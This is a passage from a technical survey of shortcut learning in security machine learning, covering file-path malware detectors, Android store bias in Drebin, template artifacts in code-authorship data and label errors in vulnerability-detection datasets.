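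Pruning corrected the performance estimate but did not change the detector. Kyadige and colleagues describe removing files only from the test set, and they compare the same trained networks on both versions of it. They do not mention cleaning the training or validation files, or retraining the networks. The networks behind the main results were therefore almost certainly trained on hash-named malware, and they would probably still raise the score of any file with such a name.

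Harmless files can have such names too. Nguyen and colleagues list `e5b355a6c7cb37ba88f6a6daa61fce5f` among the benign examples in EMBER, the public collection of Windows files they used. A deployed detector might flag such a file, and testing on the pruned set could not reveal the mistake because the pruning rule removes both harmless and malicious files with hexadecimal names.

Hash-like names may also have weakened what the combined network learned from file contents. The slope of the training penalty with respect to the score $f$ is $p-y$, so for a malicious file that already has a confidence of 0.999, the slope is about a thousandth as large as for one that the network gets completely wrong. Once the network can confidently classify a file by its hash-like name, it learns almost nothing from the file's contents. How much this mattered depends on how many malicious training files had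 such names, which Kyadige and colleagues don't report. They could have measured the effect by removing those files, retraining and comparing the two networks on the pruned test set.

The rule may have had gaps. The results for the pruned set include two ten-digit tokens, `3015798005` and `2198205786`. Digits are hexadecimal characters, so the rule as published should have removed both.

### Would the remaining cues survive a new name?

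After pruning, the highest score for a token in the malicious sample fell from 26.1 to 7.4, and more of the tokens looked like plausible reasons for the classification. Kyadige and colleagues took these tokens as evidence that the network had learned something sensible. A harder test is whether each cue would survive if an attacker changed the name.

"kmsauto" is a fairly good cue. KMS Auto is a legally dubious tool for activating Microsoft products, and Microsoft classes the file as a potentially unwanted application. People search for the tool by name, so its distributors have a reason to keep the name. The same goes for "pcrepairkit", since dubious repair software has to advertise itself as repair software. But both cues identify particular products and would not help detect malware disguised as something else.

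The token "miner" had the highest score in the pruned analysis, 9.4, but it came from the harmless files. The researchers did not find the high score surprising, because much malware secretly uses other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. They also thought that the users had probably installed these miners themselves. Unlike an honest developer, a criminal hiding a miner has good reason to call it something else. If criminals do rename their files, a detector relying on this word will mostly flag programs that people chose to install.

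Random strings such as `8o0sdtwhrxkz` made up most of the top tokens for malicious files, which the researchers tentatively attributed to obfuscation. An attacker could switch to ordinary words by changing the code that generates the names. Random strings were also not a consistent sign of malware. In the analysis of the full test set, `welivzoqf3uils` and `5iofk3xeixypt2` lowered the scores of malicious files. Windows also gives random names to files in the recycle bin and in system restore points, where most files are harmless, and the combined network sometimes missed malware there.

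The token "setup" raised the score of malicious files by 3.3 and lowered that of harmless ones by 4.4. Kyadige and colleagues suggested that it indicated an infected installer in the first case and standard software in the second, and inferred that its effect depends on its place in the path. That may be right, but the explanation is hard to refute because it fits both an increase and a decrease in the score. The word is also easy to add or remove.

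The most impressive result was on a family of Trojans, programs that pose as something harmless. Their paths all ended with `appdata\local\temp\`, then a folder named with nine random digits, then `app.exe`. About 10,000 files in the training set and 969 in the test set matched this pattern. At a false positive rate of one in a thousand, the content network caught 152 of the 969, and the combined network caught another 575. The pattern had lasted at least six weeks, from mid-November to January, so it was useful to a defender. But the attackers could have made it useless by changing one line in the program that wrote the files.

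Another group of malicious files was disguised as unfinished Chrome downloads, with names consisting of `Unconfirmed`, a six-digit number and the extension `.crdownload`. Harmless files had similar paths, and the content network and the combined network detected the malicious ones at virtually the same rate. Kyadige and colleagues took this as a sign that the combined network does not rely on the path alone. That is true, but any reasonable training procedure will give little weight to a cue that occurs equally in both classes. This result does not show that the network would ignore a cue that separated the classes in training and stopped doing so later.

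The network wrongly cleared some malicious files because their paths contained words such as "payroll", "time sheet", "steam" and "departments", which appeared mostly in the paths of harmless files in the training set. According to Kyadige and colleagues, these mistakes occurred only when the files' contents were nearly inconclusive. An attacker could still exploit this by giving a malicious file with ambiguous contents an office-related name.

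### Two hundred chosen files

Kyadige and colleagues concluded that the network was extracting useful context from paths and "not just mere data artifacts". They based this on token scores from 200 of the 249,783 test files, selected in a way that favoured the conclusion. They chose the 100 malicious files whose scores rose most when they added the path and the 100 harmless files whose scores fell most, so the path had moved all 200 scores in the right direction. This sample can show how the path helps, but it is unlikely to include malware that the path made look harmless.

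The many missed files would have made a useful second sample. Kyadige and colleagues describe these misses as rare compared with the extra detections. Their counts support this at one false alarm in 10,000, where the path added 9,099 detections and lost 475. But at one in 1,000, it added 3,601 and lost 1,799, or one lost for every two gained. The net gain of 1,802 is only 4.6% of the malicious test files, well below the 14.6 points in the averaged results. The researchers don't explain the difference. The counts may come from a single pair of trained networks.

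The Trojan family also accounts for about 16% of those 3,601 extra detections. A cue shared by one campaign can therefore provide a sizeable part of the benefit, and that part can disappear all at once.

The researchers did consider attackers. They pointed out that security products combine several detectors, and said they knew of no widespread attacks of this kind at the time. They also argued that attackers choose paths for a reason, such as avoiding disk scans or persuading someone to open the file, so changing the path could make the malware less effective.

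This last argument holds for some parts of a path. A program without administrator rights can usually write to a user's temporary folder but not to `Program Files`. The extension matters too, because Windows runs a `.scr` file as a program when someone double-clicks it but opens a `.txt` file as text. These constraints limit an attacker, but they don't apply to `app.exe`, "setup" or a random folder name, which an attacker can change without affecting how the malware runs or whom it fools. For "payroll", the argument is reversed, because the word lowers the detector's score and might also persuade an employee to open the file.

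Measuring this would require changing a file's path while keeping its contents. The researchers did the opposite once, when they kept the path of a harmless file called `task management.exe` and replaced its contents with those of a random malicious file. The score for "management" shrank considerably, which shows that the path's effect on the network's output depends on the contents. Giving malware the paths of common harmless programs would have tested the claim about attackers more directly, but Kyadige and colleagues left defences against such attacks outside the scope of their paper.

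They were cautious about deployment in places, noting that moving a file to another folder could change its score and that some organisations might consider it too risky to let the network block files by itself. For those organisations, they suggested using it to rank files for human analysts. Sophos' 2020 blog post about the work, *the file path model using context to help convict malware*, repeats the "kmsauto" and "miner" explanations and gives the size of the pruned test set. It leaves out the customers' tests and the pruning, which is an important omission.

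### Do names add anything to contents?

A detector gains nothing from reading file names that only repeat what the contents already show, and it takes on the risks of using them. Nguyen and colleagues found no gain from names on the EMBER dataset. A network trained on 2,351 features of the contents reached an F1 score, which balances missed malware against false alarms, of 0.99. Adding what another network had learned from the file names lowered the score to 0.97. They suggested that the Sophos researchers had lost information about the contents by compressing the header data into 256 numbers, and that the path only restored some of it.

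Trizna (2022), in *Quo Vadis*, tested a similar combination on files from another security vendor. He trained one network on paths, one on EMBER-style content features and one on the system calls each program made in an emulator, a simulated copy of Windows. The test files were collected three months after the training files. At a false positive rate of one in a thousand, the path network detected 33.31% of the malware, the content network 56.86%, and a model combining all three 86.28%. Trizna also reports that adding paths alone to the content network improved it. This is evidence against the idea that paths help only when the content features are poor, although EMBER's files were easy to classify and left little room for improvement.

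Trizna's path network also held up over time. At one false alarm in 100,000, it detected 34.46% of the malware in data from the training period and 33.31% three months later. (He also gives 33.31% for one false alarm in 1,000, so one figure may be an error.) Path cues can evidently last for months, but this doesn't show that they reflect attackers' behavior, because both sets came from the same vendor and its customers' habits would have lasted just as well.

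File extensions can also mislead a model because of how researchers collect files. Nguyen and colleagues trained a simpler model on three-character pieces of names. The code library extensions `.so` and `pyd` were among its strongest signs of a harmless file, and `.e`, the start of `.exe`, was among its signs of malware. A model can learn this pattern if the harmless files in a collection include more libraries than the malicious ones, and it may then give malicious libraries too low a score. Trizna collected only `.exe` programs, not `.dll` libraries, which should remove much of that difference.

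### Taking the names out

*MOLOT System Card* (Lopatkin, Mitrofanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent detector and shows the effect of removing such a cue from its input. The detector checks software packages, which are bundles of reusable code that programmers download from public registries. Attackers publish malicious packages there. The detector reads a list of a package's activities, such as "use network module", in the order the code could carry them out. In early versions, each list began with the name of the file and function where execution starts.

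The detector learned to associate strings in file paths such as "session", "init" and "setup" with harmless packages, and strings such as "encrypt" and "s3" with malicious ones. It classified `tiktok_session_lite_sdk`, a malicious package imitating a TikTok library, as harmless with a confidence of 0.9995. SHAP attributed the largest share of that prediction to "session". The word seems as plausible a reason as "payload", because many legitimate packages manage login sessions.

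Lopatkin and colleagues deleted the names from the lists and retrained the detector. It now classified the package as malicious with a confidence of 0.833, and network activity received the highest scores. Retraining changed the detector itself, which pruning a test set would not have done.

Measured performance fell after the names were removed. An existing detector that read names scored an F1 of 1.00 on JavaScript packages and 0.97 on Python packages. The first version without names scored 0.948 and 0.885, and further changes to the activity lists raised these scores to 0.966 and 0.926. Lopatkin and colleagues warn that the scores with and without names are not directly comparable. The newer versions also judge individual files instead of whole packages, so removing the names cannot account for the whole drop. Choosing a detector by validation score alone would have kept the shortcut,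 as it would have with the newsgroup classifier.

Even with the shortcut removed, the detector was not accurate enough to run without human review. In a two-month trial at the company that built it, it scanned 2,672 packages and raised false alarms on about 247 of them (9.24%).

A file name can also become less useful for detection as attackers adapt. Python runs a package's `setup.py` file automatically during installation, which makes it a convenient place for malicious code. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) found the malicious code in that file in 35 of 92 packages, or 38%, compared with 68.6% in an earlier study. It suggests that attackers may be avoiding the file because security tools watch it closely. The two studies examined different packages, so some of the difference may come from the samples.

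A detector that reads only file contents can still learn spurious features. Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, fitted small decision trees to imitate a malware classifier and inspected the most important features by hand. Between 85% and 90% of these features were traces of packing, header data or fragments of text, and had nothing to do with malicious behaviour. Packing compresses or encrypts a program, and both criminals and ordinary developers use it. In all six of the main experiments, every malicious file was packed, while the share of harmless files that were packed varied from none to all. The results therefore depend partly on how Mohammed and Zhang composed their data, which was the effect they wanted to study. The content network in the Sophos study may likewise have learned shortcuts, which an analysis of path tokens could not detect.

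Some recent methods use names without learning a list of suspicious words. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) includes a simple check that flags any process whose program name or path is missing from records of harmless activity. The check serves as a partial-input baseline for more elaborate intrusion detectors. Checking the exact command line instead generally caught more attacks but raised many more false alarms, with false positive rates of 9.2% and 27.7% on two of the datasets. A random name will trigger a check like this, but an attacker may get past it by copying a familiar one.

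*Name2Pkg* (2026) tests whether an Android app's displayed name fits its package name, the identifier the system uses for it. It cites earlier research in which fake apps often imitated official apps' names but rarely reused their package names. The displayed name has to stay close to the original to fool anyone, so an attacker can't change it freely. But the paper also cites research showing that attackers can manipulate both names, and a fake app with a well-chosen package name might still pass the test.

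## App stores and copied templates in Android and code authorship data

The naming habits of Sophos' customers marked some of the malware in one collection. In research on Android apps, the harmless apps often come from Google's official store and the malicious ones from elsewhere, so a classifier can do well by recognising where an app came from. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) showed this for a well-known Android detector. It also found a related problem in the data used to test whether software can identify programmers from their code.

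### Thirty security papers

Arp and colleagues first surveyed 30 papers from ten years of the four leading security conferences. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten common mistakes, and a third helped settle disagreements. Sampling bias, where the collected data do not represent the data a system will face, affected 90% of the papers at least partly. The reviewers found clear spurious correlations in 20% of the papers.

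The second figure is probably too low. The reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt, and they could not judge some papers because the researchers had not tried to explain their models' decisions. Arp and colleagues therefore recommend using explanation methods as a routine check.

### Drebin's strings

Their Android experiment used the features of Drebin, a detector that Arp had helped to develop. According to the abstract of *Drebin* (2014), the detector caught 94% of the malware in a large dataset with few false alarms and could show users the patterns behind a warning.

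Drebin turns an app into a set of strings. Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection*, describe eight kinds. Four come from the manifest, a file in which the app declares the hardware it needs, the permissions it requests, its components and the system events it responds to. The other four come from the code: restricted system calls, suspicious system calls, permissions the app actually uses, and network addresses. The score is a weighted sum,

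$$f(x)=b+\sum_j w_jx_j,$$

where $x_j$ is 1 if the app contains string $j$ and 0 if it does not. An explanation lists $w_jx_j$ for each string, which is simply the weight of every string present. Deleting a string from the input changes the score by exactly that weight, so the explanation is as faithful as the one for the `payload` classifier.

Drebin learns its weights with a linear support vector machine, which in its standard form minimises

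$$\frac12\sum_j w_j^2+C\sum_i\max\bigl(0,\,1-y_if(x_i)\bigr),$$

with $y_i=1$ for malicious apps and $-1$ for harmless ones. The second sum penalises training apps that fall on the wrong side of the threshold or within one point of it. The first keeps the weights small, and the constant $C$ sets the balance.

Keeping the weights small spreads credit among strings that occur together. If $k$ strings always appear as a group, only the total $S$ of their weights affects the score, and the weights stay smallest when each string gets $S/k$. Suppose apps from one store share a hundred strings that always appear together. Those strings could move the score by 4 points while none had a weight above 0.04. An analyst who read only the ten highest weights might never notice the store's effect.

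### One class from each store

Many researchers take their apps from AndroZoo, an archive that held more than 11 million apps from 18 sources when Arp and colleagues examined it. About 80% of apps drawn at random came from Google Play. Among apps that ten virus scanners had flagged, about 70% came from Chinese stores. A researcher who labels unflagged apps harmless and heavily flagged ones malicious will therefore unintentionally draw the two classes from mostly different stores.

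To measure the effect, Arp and colleagues combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese stores, Anzhi and AppChina. They built a second dataset from the same harmless apps and 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. Each malicious app in both datasets had been flagged by at least ten scanners. The researchers trained one classifier on Drebin's strings and another on the features of OPSEQS, a detector based on sequences of machine instructions.

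| Features | Source of malware | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Chinese stores | 0.964 | 0.968 | 0.994 |
| Drebin | Google Play | 0.846 | 0.930 | 0.980 |
| OPSEQS | Chinese stores | 0.883 | 0.822 | 0.972 |
| OPSEQS | Google Play | 0.734 | 0.713 | 0.948 |

If all the apps came from Google Play, the Drebin classifier would miss 154 of every 1,000 malicious apps instead of 36, and it would wrongly flag about 64 of every 10,000 harmless apps instead of about 32. Accuracy would barely change because harmless apps are so common in the data that a program calling every app harmless would be 91% accurate.

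Google's own checks may make the malware on Google Play harder to detect, but a further experiment makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Arp and colleagues trained and tested Drebin within single stores, again with 10,000 harmless and 1,000 malicious apps each. The F1 score was 0.879 for Google Play, 0.838 for Anzhi and 0.807 for AppChina, compared with 0.970 when malware from the two Chinese stores was combined with harmless apps from Google Play. Malware from Anzhi and AppChina was therefore easier to detect when the harmless apps came from a different store. Some of the gap may also arise because harmless apps in those two stores resemble malware more closely.

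### Reading `play.google.com` as a good sign

The address `play.google.com` was one of the five strings that pointed most strongly to a harmless app. Arp and colleagues concluded that the classifier had learned to tell the stores apart. An app might include the address to ask users for a rating or advertise the developer's other apps, and a developer who publishes only on Anzhi has less reason to include it.

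Anyone can put the Google Play address into an app, including an attacker whose app has never been in the store. An analyst could still easily mistake the address for a sign of legitimacy, because an app that mentions the official store seems likely to come from there. *Drebin*, a set of slides about the detector by Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2017), states that Android malware spreads mostly through alternative markets, which makes an app from the official store seem likely to be safe. However, the malware in the second dataset had reached Google Play itself.

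The belief that official apps are safer has some basis. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 95% of the harmless apps in AndroZoo and 30% of the malicious ones had appeared on Google Play. Within that archive, presence on Google Play therefore divides the odds that an app is malware by about three. In the dataset with Chinese malware, however, the store from which the researchers took an app completely determines its label, so the classifier learned a greatly exaggerated version of a real tendency.

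Whether this tendency is useful depends on who uses the detector. When phone owners install apps from many stores, an app's origin is real evidence. Recording the store at installation would still be safer than looking for a string that anyone can add. For a company screening uploads to its own store, every app has the same origin, so the cue is useless. Arp and colleagues therefore advise researchers to define a system's objective before judging what it has learned.

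Removing the address would not have solved the problem. The classifier that used OPSEQS features also lost recall when the malware came from Google Play, and the drop was slightly larger. Apps from different stores evidently differ in many ways, so a classifier can still use other differences when one is removed.

### Swapping the stores

Chow and colleagues trained five detectors, including Drebin, on one pairing of stores and tested them on the opposite pairing. Arp and colleagues had not run this test in their study five years earlier. Chow and colleagues collected 15,000 harmless and 15,000 malicious apps from Google Play, and the same numbers from all other markets combined. They drew sets of 20,000 apps for training and 5,000 for testing from this collection.

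| Training data | Test data | F1, Drebin | F1, range over five detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes from Google Play | same | 0.776 | 0.524–0.841 |
| Both classes from other markets | same | 0.658 | 0.514–0.782 |
| Both classes from Google Play | both from other markets | 0.265 | 0.227–0.298 |
| Both classes from other markets | both from Google Play | 0.415 | 0.262–0.416 |
| One class from Google Play, one from other markets | same pairing | 0.899 | 0.814–0.936 |
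| One class from Google Play, one from other markets | reversed pairing | 0.082 | 0.061–0.082 |

An F1 score of 0.899 means roughly two mistakes for every nine malicious apps caught. At 0.082, Drebin made about 22 mistakes for each malicious app it caught. All five detectors relied so heavily on which store an app came from that they failed almost completely once the stores were swapped.

The detectors in the third and fourth rows could not have used the store as a shortcut, because both classes came from the same source during training, but they still did badly on apps from the other source. Drawing both classes from one store, as Chow and colleagues recommend, gives a reliable estimate of performance on that store but little information about performance on others. They also advise researchers who use several markets to report results for each one. Training on equal parts of both sources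 helped considerably, with Drebin scoring 0.740 on Google Play and 0.659 on the other markets.

Researchers still use datasets with this flaw. In APIGraph, which Chow and colleagues examined, practically all harmless apps had appeared on Google Play, while 82% of the malicious ones came from VirusShare, a malware archive. All five detectors scored higher on APIGraph than on Transcendent, a dataset that covers the same years but where about half of the malware had been on Google Play. The datasets also differ in how many scanners had to flag an app for it to count as malware and in how the apps were dated, so the stores account for only part of the difference in scores.

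### Library names and collection dates

Most Android apps contain code from libraries for advertising, payments or statistics. If a detector used a library's name as a shortcut, the name would look like a meaningful feature because it suggests something about what the app does. There is little evidence that detectors rely on such names.

In the best example, Liu and colleagues trained Drebin on malware from 2010–2012 and harmless apps from 2018–2020, a mismatch like those they had found in six earlier studies. The detector was 99% accurate, compared with 92% when both classes covered the same ten years. One of the strongest signs of a harmless app was `com.google.android.gms.ads.adactivity`, a component of Google's advertising library, with an average score of 0.92. Google added it to Play services in 2013, so the older malware was very unlikely to contain it. When Liu and colleagues swapped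 the two date ranges, the same component became a sign of malware, with an average score of 0.59.

Either result would be easy to explain after the fact. A Google advertising component might suggest an ordinary app funded by advertisements, or it might suggest adware. The call `getDeviceId`, which reads a phone's unique identifier, seems an even more plausible sign of malware, because spyware would want that identifier. It was a strong sign of malware when the malware was older than the harmless apps. But Android had discouraged developers from using the call since 2017, and when the harmless apps were the older ones, it became a weak sign of a harmless app.

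Liu and colleagues also tested each detector on data with the opposite mismatch. Accuracy fell from 99% to 14% in one direction and to 9% in the other, below the 50% expected from guessing. These tests changed every time-related cue at once, so they do not show how much the advertising library contributed. But the library's score reversed, which shows that a library name can indicate either malware or a benign app depending on when researchers collected the apps.

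Gu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Third-Party Library Detection*, counted libraries in 4,681 harmless and 1,018 malicious apps from 2020 to 2025. Google's service packages were more common in the harmless apps. The analytics library `com.yandex.metrica` and Kotlin's coroutine libraries, which help a program run several tasks at once, were more common in the malware. Gu and colleagues suggested that the analytics library might be used to invade users' privacy, and that coroutines could help malware run stealthily or evade detection.

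These explanations may be right, but the counts do not support them over more ordinary ones. Yandex is a Russian company, so its library could indicate where an app's developers or users were. Coroutines are common in modern Android programming and could indicate when someone wrote an app. The comparison did not match the two classes by store or year. It also involved no classifier, so it cannot show that any detector uses these libraries as shortcuts.

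Gu and colleagues removed library code and then tested Malscan, a detector that analyses the graph of which functions call which others. Removing up to 70% of this graph left Malscan's F1 score at 86–88%, which suggests that it did not need the libraries to do well on this collection. The earlier study *An Investigation into the Use of Common Libraries in Android Apps* (2015) compiled lists of 1,113 common libraries and 240 advertising libraries, and reported that malware classifiers can benefit from excluding them. Neither result shows how a detector would respond to a counterfactual edit that adds a single library to an app or removes one, which would be the direct test.

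### Templates copied between contest tasks

Authorship attribution identifies who wrote a program from habits such as naming, layout and the choice of loops. Researchers often test it on entries from Google Code Jam, a former programming contest. All contestants solve the same tasks, so a classifier cannot tell them apart by what their programs do.

Arp and colleagues used 1,632 C++ files from the 2017 contest, in which 204 authors each solved the same eight tasks. They compared each author's files with one another and found that most authors copied code from task to task. Contestants have limited time, so they prepare personal templates with code they might need and paste the whole template into every solution, where much of it goes unused.

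The researchers wrote a tool that removes unused code and used it to test two leading attribution systems, one based on a recurrent neural network and the other on random forests. When they trained both systems on the original files and removed unused code only from the test files, accuracy fell by 48%. After they removed it from the training files as well and retrained the systems, accuracy was only 6% and 7% below its original level.

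Both tests are needed, because the first shows what the existing classifiers depend on and the second shows how well a classifier can do without the unused code. A researcher who ran only the first might conclude that contest programs contain little personal style apart from templates. With only the second, the researcher might decide that templates hardly matter and keep the original classifier, which loses about half its accuracy on files without them. The case resembles the earlier example of two cues that predict the label equally well, because the original classifiers relied mostly on the template although the rest of the code could identify authors nearly as well.

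The 48% also needs careful interpretation. Some of the fall may have occurred because the original systems were trained on few files without templates, and because deleting a large block changes a file's length and the proportions of what remains. The test could also understate the templates' influence, since the cleaning tool removes only code that a program does not use. If a solution calls a shortcut defined in the template, that part stays, so the retrained systems may still recognise some templates.

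*OCEAN* (2024) reports that many Code Jam contest files include automatically generated comments with an `@author` tag, which make attribution trivial.

### Is a template part of a programmer's style?

Arp and colleagues count unused template code as an artifact rather than as coding style. One could object that templates are among the most personal code, because the programmer wrote or chose them and reuses them across tasks.

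Eisenstein's criterion, which separated the file name from the download code in the `payload` example, can't separate copied templates from a programmer's own style. Pasting someone else's template into a program doesn't change who wrote the rest of it, and neither does changing the indentation, the variable names or the type of loop. All these features of style result from who wrote the program, and editing them later can't change who that was. The label is therefore counterfactually invariant to all of them, so the criterion would reject good evidence along with bad.

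The value of a trace depends on whether it will be present and trustworthy where the classifier is used. Someone trying to link two accounts in the same contest can expect the template to turn up again, and removing it would discard some of the best evidence. An investigator cannot expect to find a contest template in a leaked program or a piece of malware. In a dispute over who wrote a program, the template may be present but misleading, because contest solutions are public and anyone can copy a template from them.

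Unused code is also unusually easy to remove because the program behaves the same without it. Arp and colleagues showed that a tool can delete it automatically, and an author who wants to stay anonymous could remove it the same way. Automatic formatters can erase layout almost as easily, but disguising how an author divides a problem into functions takes more work.

### From contests to coursework

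Critics had doubted the contest data for years. *Git Blame Who?* (2017) described the data as laboratory conditions and used code from GitHub. In *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms*, Yemets and Horváth (2026) tested how well attribution transfers from contest code to student work, where a teacher might use it to check whether students wrote their own programs.

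A fine-tuned version of CodeBERT, a language model trained on code, was tested only on tasks it had not seen the author solve. It named the right author 70.7% of the time among the 1,000 most active Code Jam contestants. On four fixed assignments from 690 students, it was right 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.14% for guessing. On open projects by 812 students, it was right 0.06% of the time, which is below chance.

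Templates may help to explain the gap. Contestants bring their own, which makes their files easy to tell apart, while students often start from the same skeleton supplied by a teacher, which makes their files look alike. Yemets and Horváth list both among the likely causes. CodeBERT's input was also limited to the first 512 tokens of each file, and C++ programmers generally have to put shared definitions near the top, so templates may have made up a good part of the input in the contest data. But Yemets and Horváth did not retrain the model without the templates, so their results cannot show how much the templates contributed.

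The amount of code per author also matters. The students had submitted only three or four programs each on average. When contestants had ten solutions each, accuracy fell to 27.9% among 636 authors in one year's data and 11.3% among 1,000 in another's. But adding code improved accuracy far less for students than for contestants. In a companion study, going from 5 to 13 solutions per contestant raised accuracy from 53.5% to 93.7%, while going from 5 to 15 files per student raised it only from 4.3% to 7.8%. Some student code did carry a signal, since the best model identified 37% of authors in a Python course with 500 students.

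Yemets and Horváth conclude that accuracy on contest code cannot justify using these tools on coursework. They would accept attribution at most as a weak screening signal that a person always reviews, never as the only evidence of misconduct.

### Seventy-two papers on language models

*Chasing Shadows*, a newer survey by Evertz, Risse and colleagues, including Arp and Quiring (2025), covers 72 papers on security research that relies on large language models. The papers appeared at leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. The team judged spurious correlations to be present in four papers, partly present in one and likely in another 17, or 31% in total. Only two of these 22 papers discussed the problem.

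The rise from 20% to 31% does not show that the problem has grown, because the older survey had no "likely" category and resolved doubts in the authors' favour. The share of papers marked as clearly affected fell from 20% to 5.6%. The 17 likely cases are more informative. Evertz and colleagues used that label when they strongly suspected a problem but had no explicit evidence, and they note that researchers often fail to identify spurious correlations when they use a language model as a black box.

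## Vulnerability detectors that score well on word counts

In the survey by Evertz and colleagues, papers on finding and repairing vulnerabilities had the most pitfalls on average. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit. Detectors usually read a single function, a block of code that other parts of a program can call, and label it vulnerable or secure. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) found that 88% of 81 papers from leading security and software engineering venues defined the task this way.

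A function often doesn't contain enough information to determine its label, so a detector that scores well anyway may be using a shortcut.

### One function in two programs

This small C function copies a name into a buffer, a fixed stretch of memory, and prints it:

```c
void greet(const char *name) {
    char buf[16];
    strcpy(buf, name);
    puts(buf);
}
```

`strcpy` copies characters until it reaches the zero byte that ends every C string, without checking whether they fit in the buffer. The buffer here has room for 15 characters and the zero byte. A 20-character name makes `strcpy` write 21 bytes, and the last five overwrite whatever lies next to the buffer. An attacker who chooses the name may be able to crash the program or take control of it.

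Suppose one program passes `greet` a name straight from the network, and another first rejects names longer than 15 characters. The function causes a vulnerability only in the first program, but its text is the same in both. A detector that reads only this text must give the same answer for both programs, so it will be wrong about one of them.

A detector that sees only a function's text can still make an informed guess about whether the function is vulnerable. If unchecked calls to `strcpy` cause vulnerabilities more often than other code does, such a call is legitimate evidence of risk. But if a given function is vulnerable in a share $q$ of the programs that contain it, the detector can be right in at most a share $\max(q,1-q)$ of those programs.

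### VulDeePecker and the missing numbers

Arp and colleagues looked for shortcuts in VulDeePecker, a neural network from 2018 that reads short snippets of code. They used 39,757 snippets involving buffers, 10,444 of them labelled vulnerable. While reading some by hand, they noticed that certain buffer sizes seemed to occur in only one class, so they counted how often those sizes occurred.

| Buffer size | Occurrences | Share in snippets labelled secure |
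|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 75.7% |
| 32 | 116 | 99.1% |
| 100 | 6,364 | 67.8% |
| 128 | 26 | 92.3% |
| 1,024 | 100 | 96.0% |

About 74% of the snippets are labelled secure, so sizes 3 and 100 are weak clues at best. The other three sizes are nearly always in secure snippets, but they occur only 242 times in total. At most 0.6% of the snippets contain one of them, so they could not have raised a detector's score much.

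VulDeePecker could not have read them anyway. Its preprocessing replaces variable names and numbers with placeholders such as `VAR0` and `INT1`, then cuts each snippet to 50 tokens. Take two snippets that differ only in their buffer sizes:

```c
char data[100]; char dest[50];  memcpy(dest, data, sizeof(data));
char data[50];  char dest[100]; memcpy(dest, data, sizeof(data));
```

`memcpy` copies a stated number of bytes, here the full size of `data`. The first snippet writes 100 bytes into a buffer of 50, and the second is safe. If the placeholders follow the order of appearance, both turn into the same text:

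```c
char VAR0[INT0]; char VAR1[INT1]; memcpy(VAR1, VAR0, sizeof(VAR0));
```

Arp and colleagues acknowledge that the placeholders hide whether data fits its buffer, and that cutting a snippet short can remove the line needed to determine this. The buffer sizes are therefore a spurious correlation in the data, but VulDeePecker could not use them directly as a shortcut. At most, the placeholders may show that two sizes differ, but not which is larger.

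To examine the network itself, Arp and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to score every token in the training snippets, then counted how often each one ranked among a snippet's ten most important. `INT1` did so in 70.8% of snippets, the opening bracket in 61.1%, the closing square bracket in 32.1% and the comma in 26.0%. Brackets and commas are common in both classes, and number placeholders such as `INT1` often stand for buffer sizes. They concluded that VulDeePecker relies on combinations of artifacts.

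These counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because common tokens get into top-ten lists by chance. If a snippet of 50 tokens has four opening brackets, a random selection of ten tokens will include at least one of them with probability

$$1-\binom{46}{10}\Big/\binom{50}{10}\approx 0.60.$$

The figure for the opening bracket may only reflect how common brackets are in C code. `INT1` would have to occur about five times in every snippet to reach its figure by chance, so the network probably depends on it.

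Even that dependence need not be a shortcut. A C string needs an extra byte for its final zero, so careful programmers reserve `strlen(s) + 1` bytes, and forgetting the `+ 1` is a common cause of overflows. The counts don't separate placeholders for this 1, which are sound evidence, from placeholders for buffer sizes, which give the network little information beyond the presence of a number.

Arp and colleagues compared VulDeePecker with a simpler model, a linear support vector machine trained on runs of three consecutive tokens. At a false positive rate of 2.9%, the linear model detected 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets, while VulDeePecker detected 81.8% with 18 times as many parameters. The linear model ignores where in a snippet each run occurs, so it serves as a partial-input baseline. Short runs of tokens are therefore enough to predict most of the labels in this collection.

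One possible reason for these scores is repetitive data. *Emerging Results in Using Explainable AI to Improve Software Vulnerability Prediction* (Al Debeyan, Hall and Madeyski, 2025) cites earlier research that often found synthetic or duplicate code in the training data of VulDeePecker and three other detectors.

Arp and colleagues inferred that VulDeePecker probably combines special tokens instead of following the order of the code. That may be right, but a network that followed the order badly would also score below the linear model. A more direct test would be to rearrange the statements in each snippet and check whether VulDeePecker's predictions change.

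### Three hundred functions checked by hand

Later detectors learned mostly from larger datasets of real code. The collectors look for commits (recorded changes to a program) that fix a vulnerability, then label the earlier version of every function those commits changed as vulnerable.

Risse and colleagues checked these labels in BigVul and Devign, the two most popular datasets in their survey, and in the newer DiverseVul. They drew 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each. Two security researchers separately studied every function along with the commit that fixed it and any public report of the flaw. The work took more than 150 hours. The two researchers agreed on 82% of the functions and settled the rest by discussion.

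Only 151 of the 300 functions were the source of a vulnerability, while 146 had the wrong label and three remained undecided. In 71 of the mislabeled cases, the function had changed only because of a fix elsewhere. For example, a programmer who repairs an overflow by adding a size parameter to a function also has to edit every function that calls it. In another 41 cases, the collectors had misidentified the commit as a security fix, and in 34 the change was unrelated, such as a new comment.

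The two researchers then asked whether a reader could recognise each of the 151 real vulnerabilities from the function alone. They agreed in 98% of cases, and finally concluded that a reader could not recognise any of them. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2025), the later version of the paper, reports that 73 depended on what another function does, 64 on the arguments the function receives, and the remaining 14 on type declarations, global definitions or the system the program runs on. For example, one function in DiverseVul divides by `num_splits` and crashes if it is zero, but a reader can't tell whether it is ever zero without seeing the code that calls the function.

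Risse and colleagues also tried the reverse with 90 functions labelled secure. For 82 of them, they could devise a context that would make the function vulnerable. This standard is easy to meet, because many C functions crash if the caller passes an invalid pointer. The result shows that a function's text rarely rules out a vulnerability, but it doesn't show that these 82 functions are likely to cause one.

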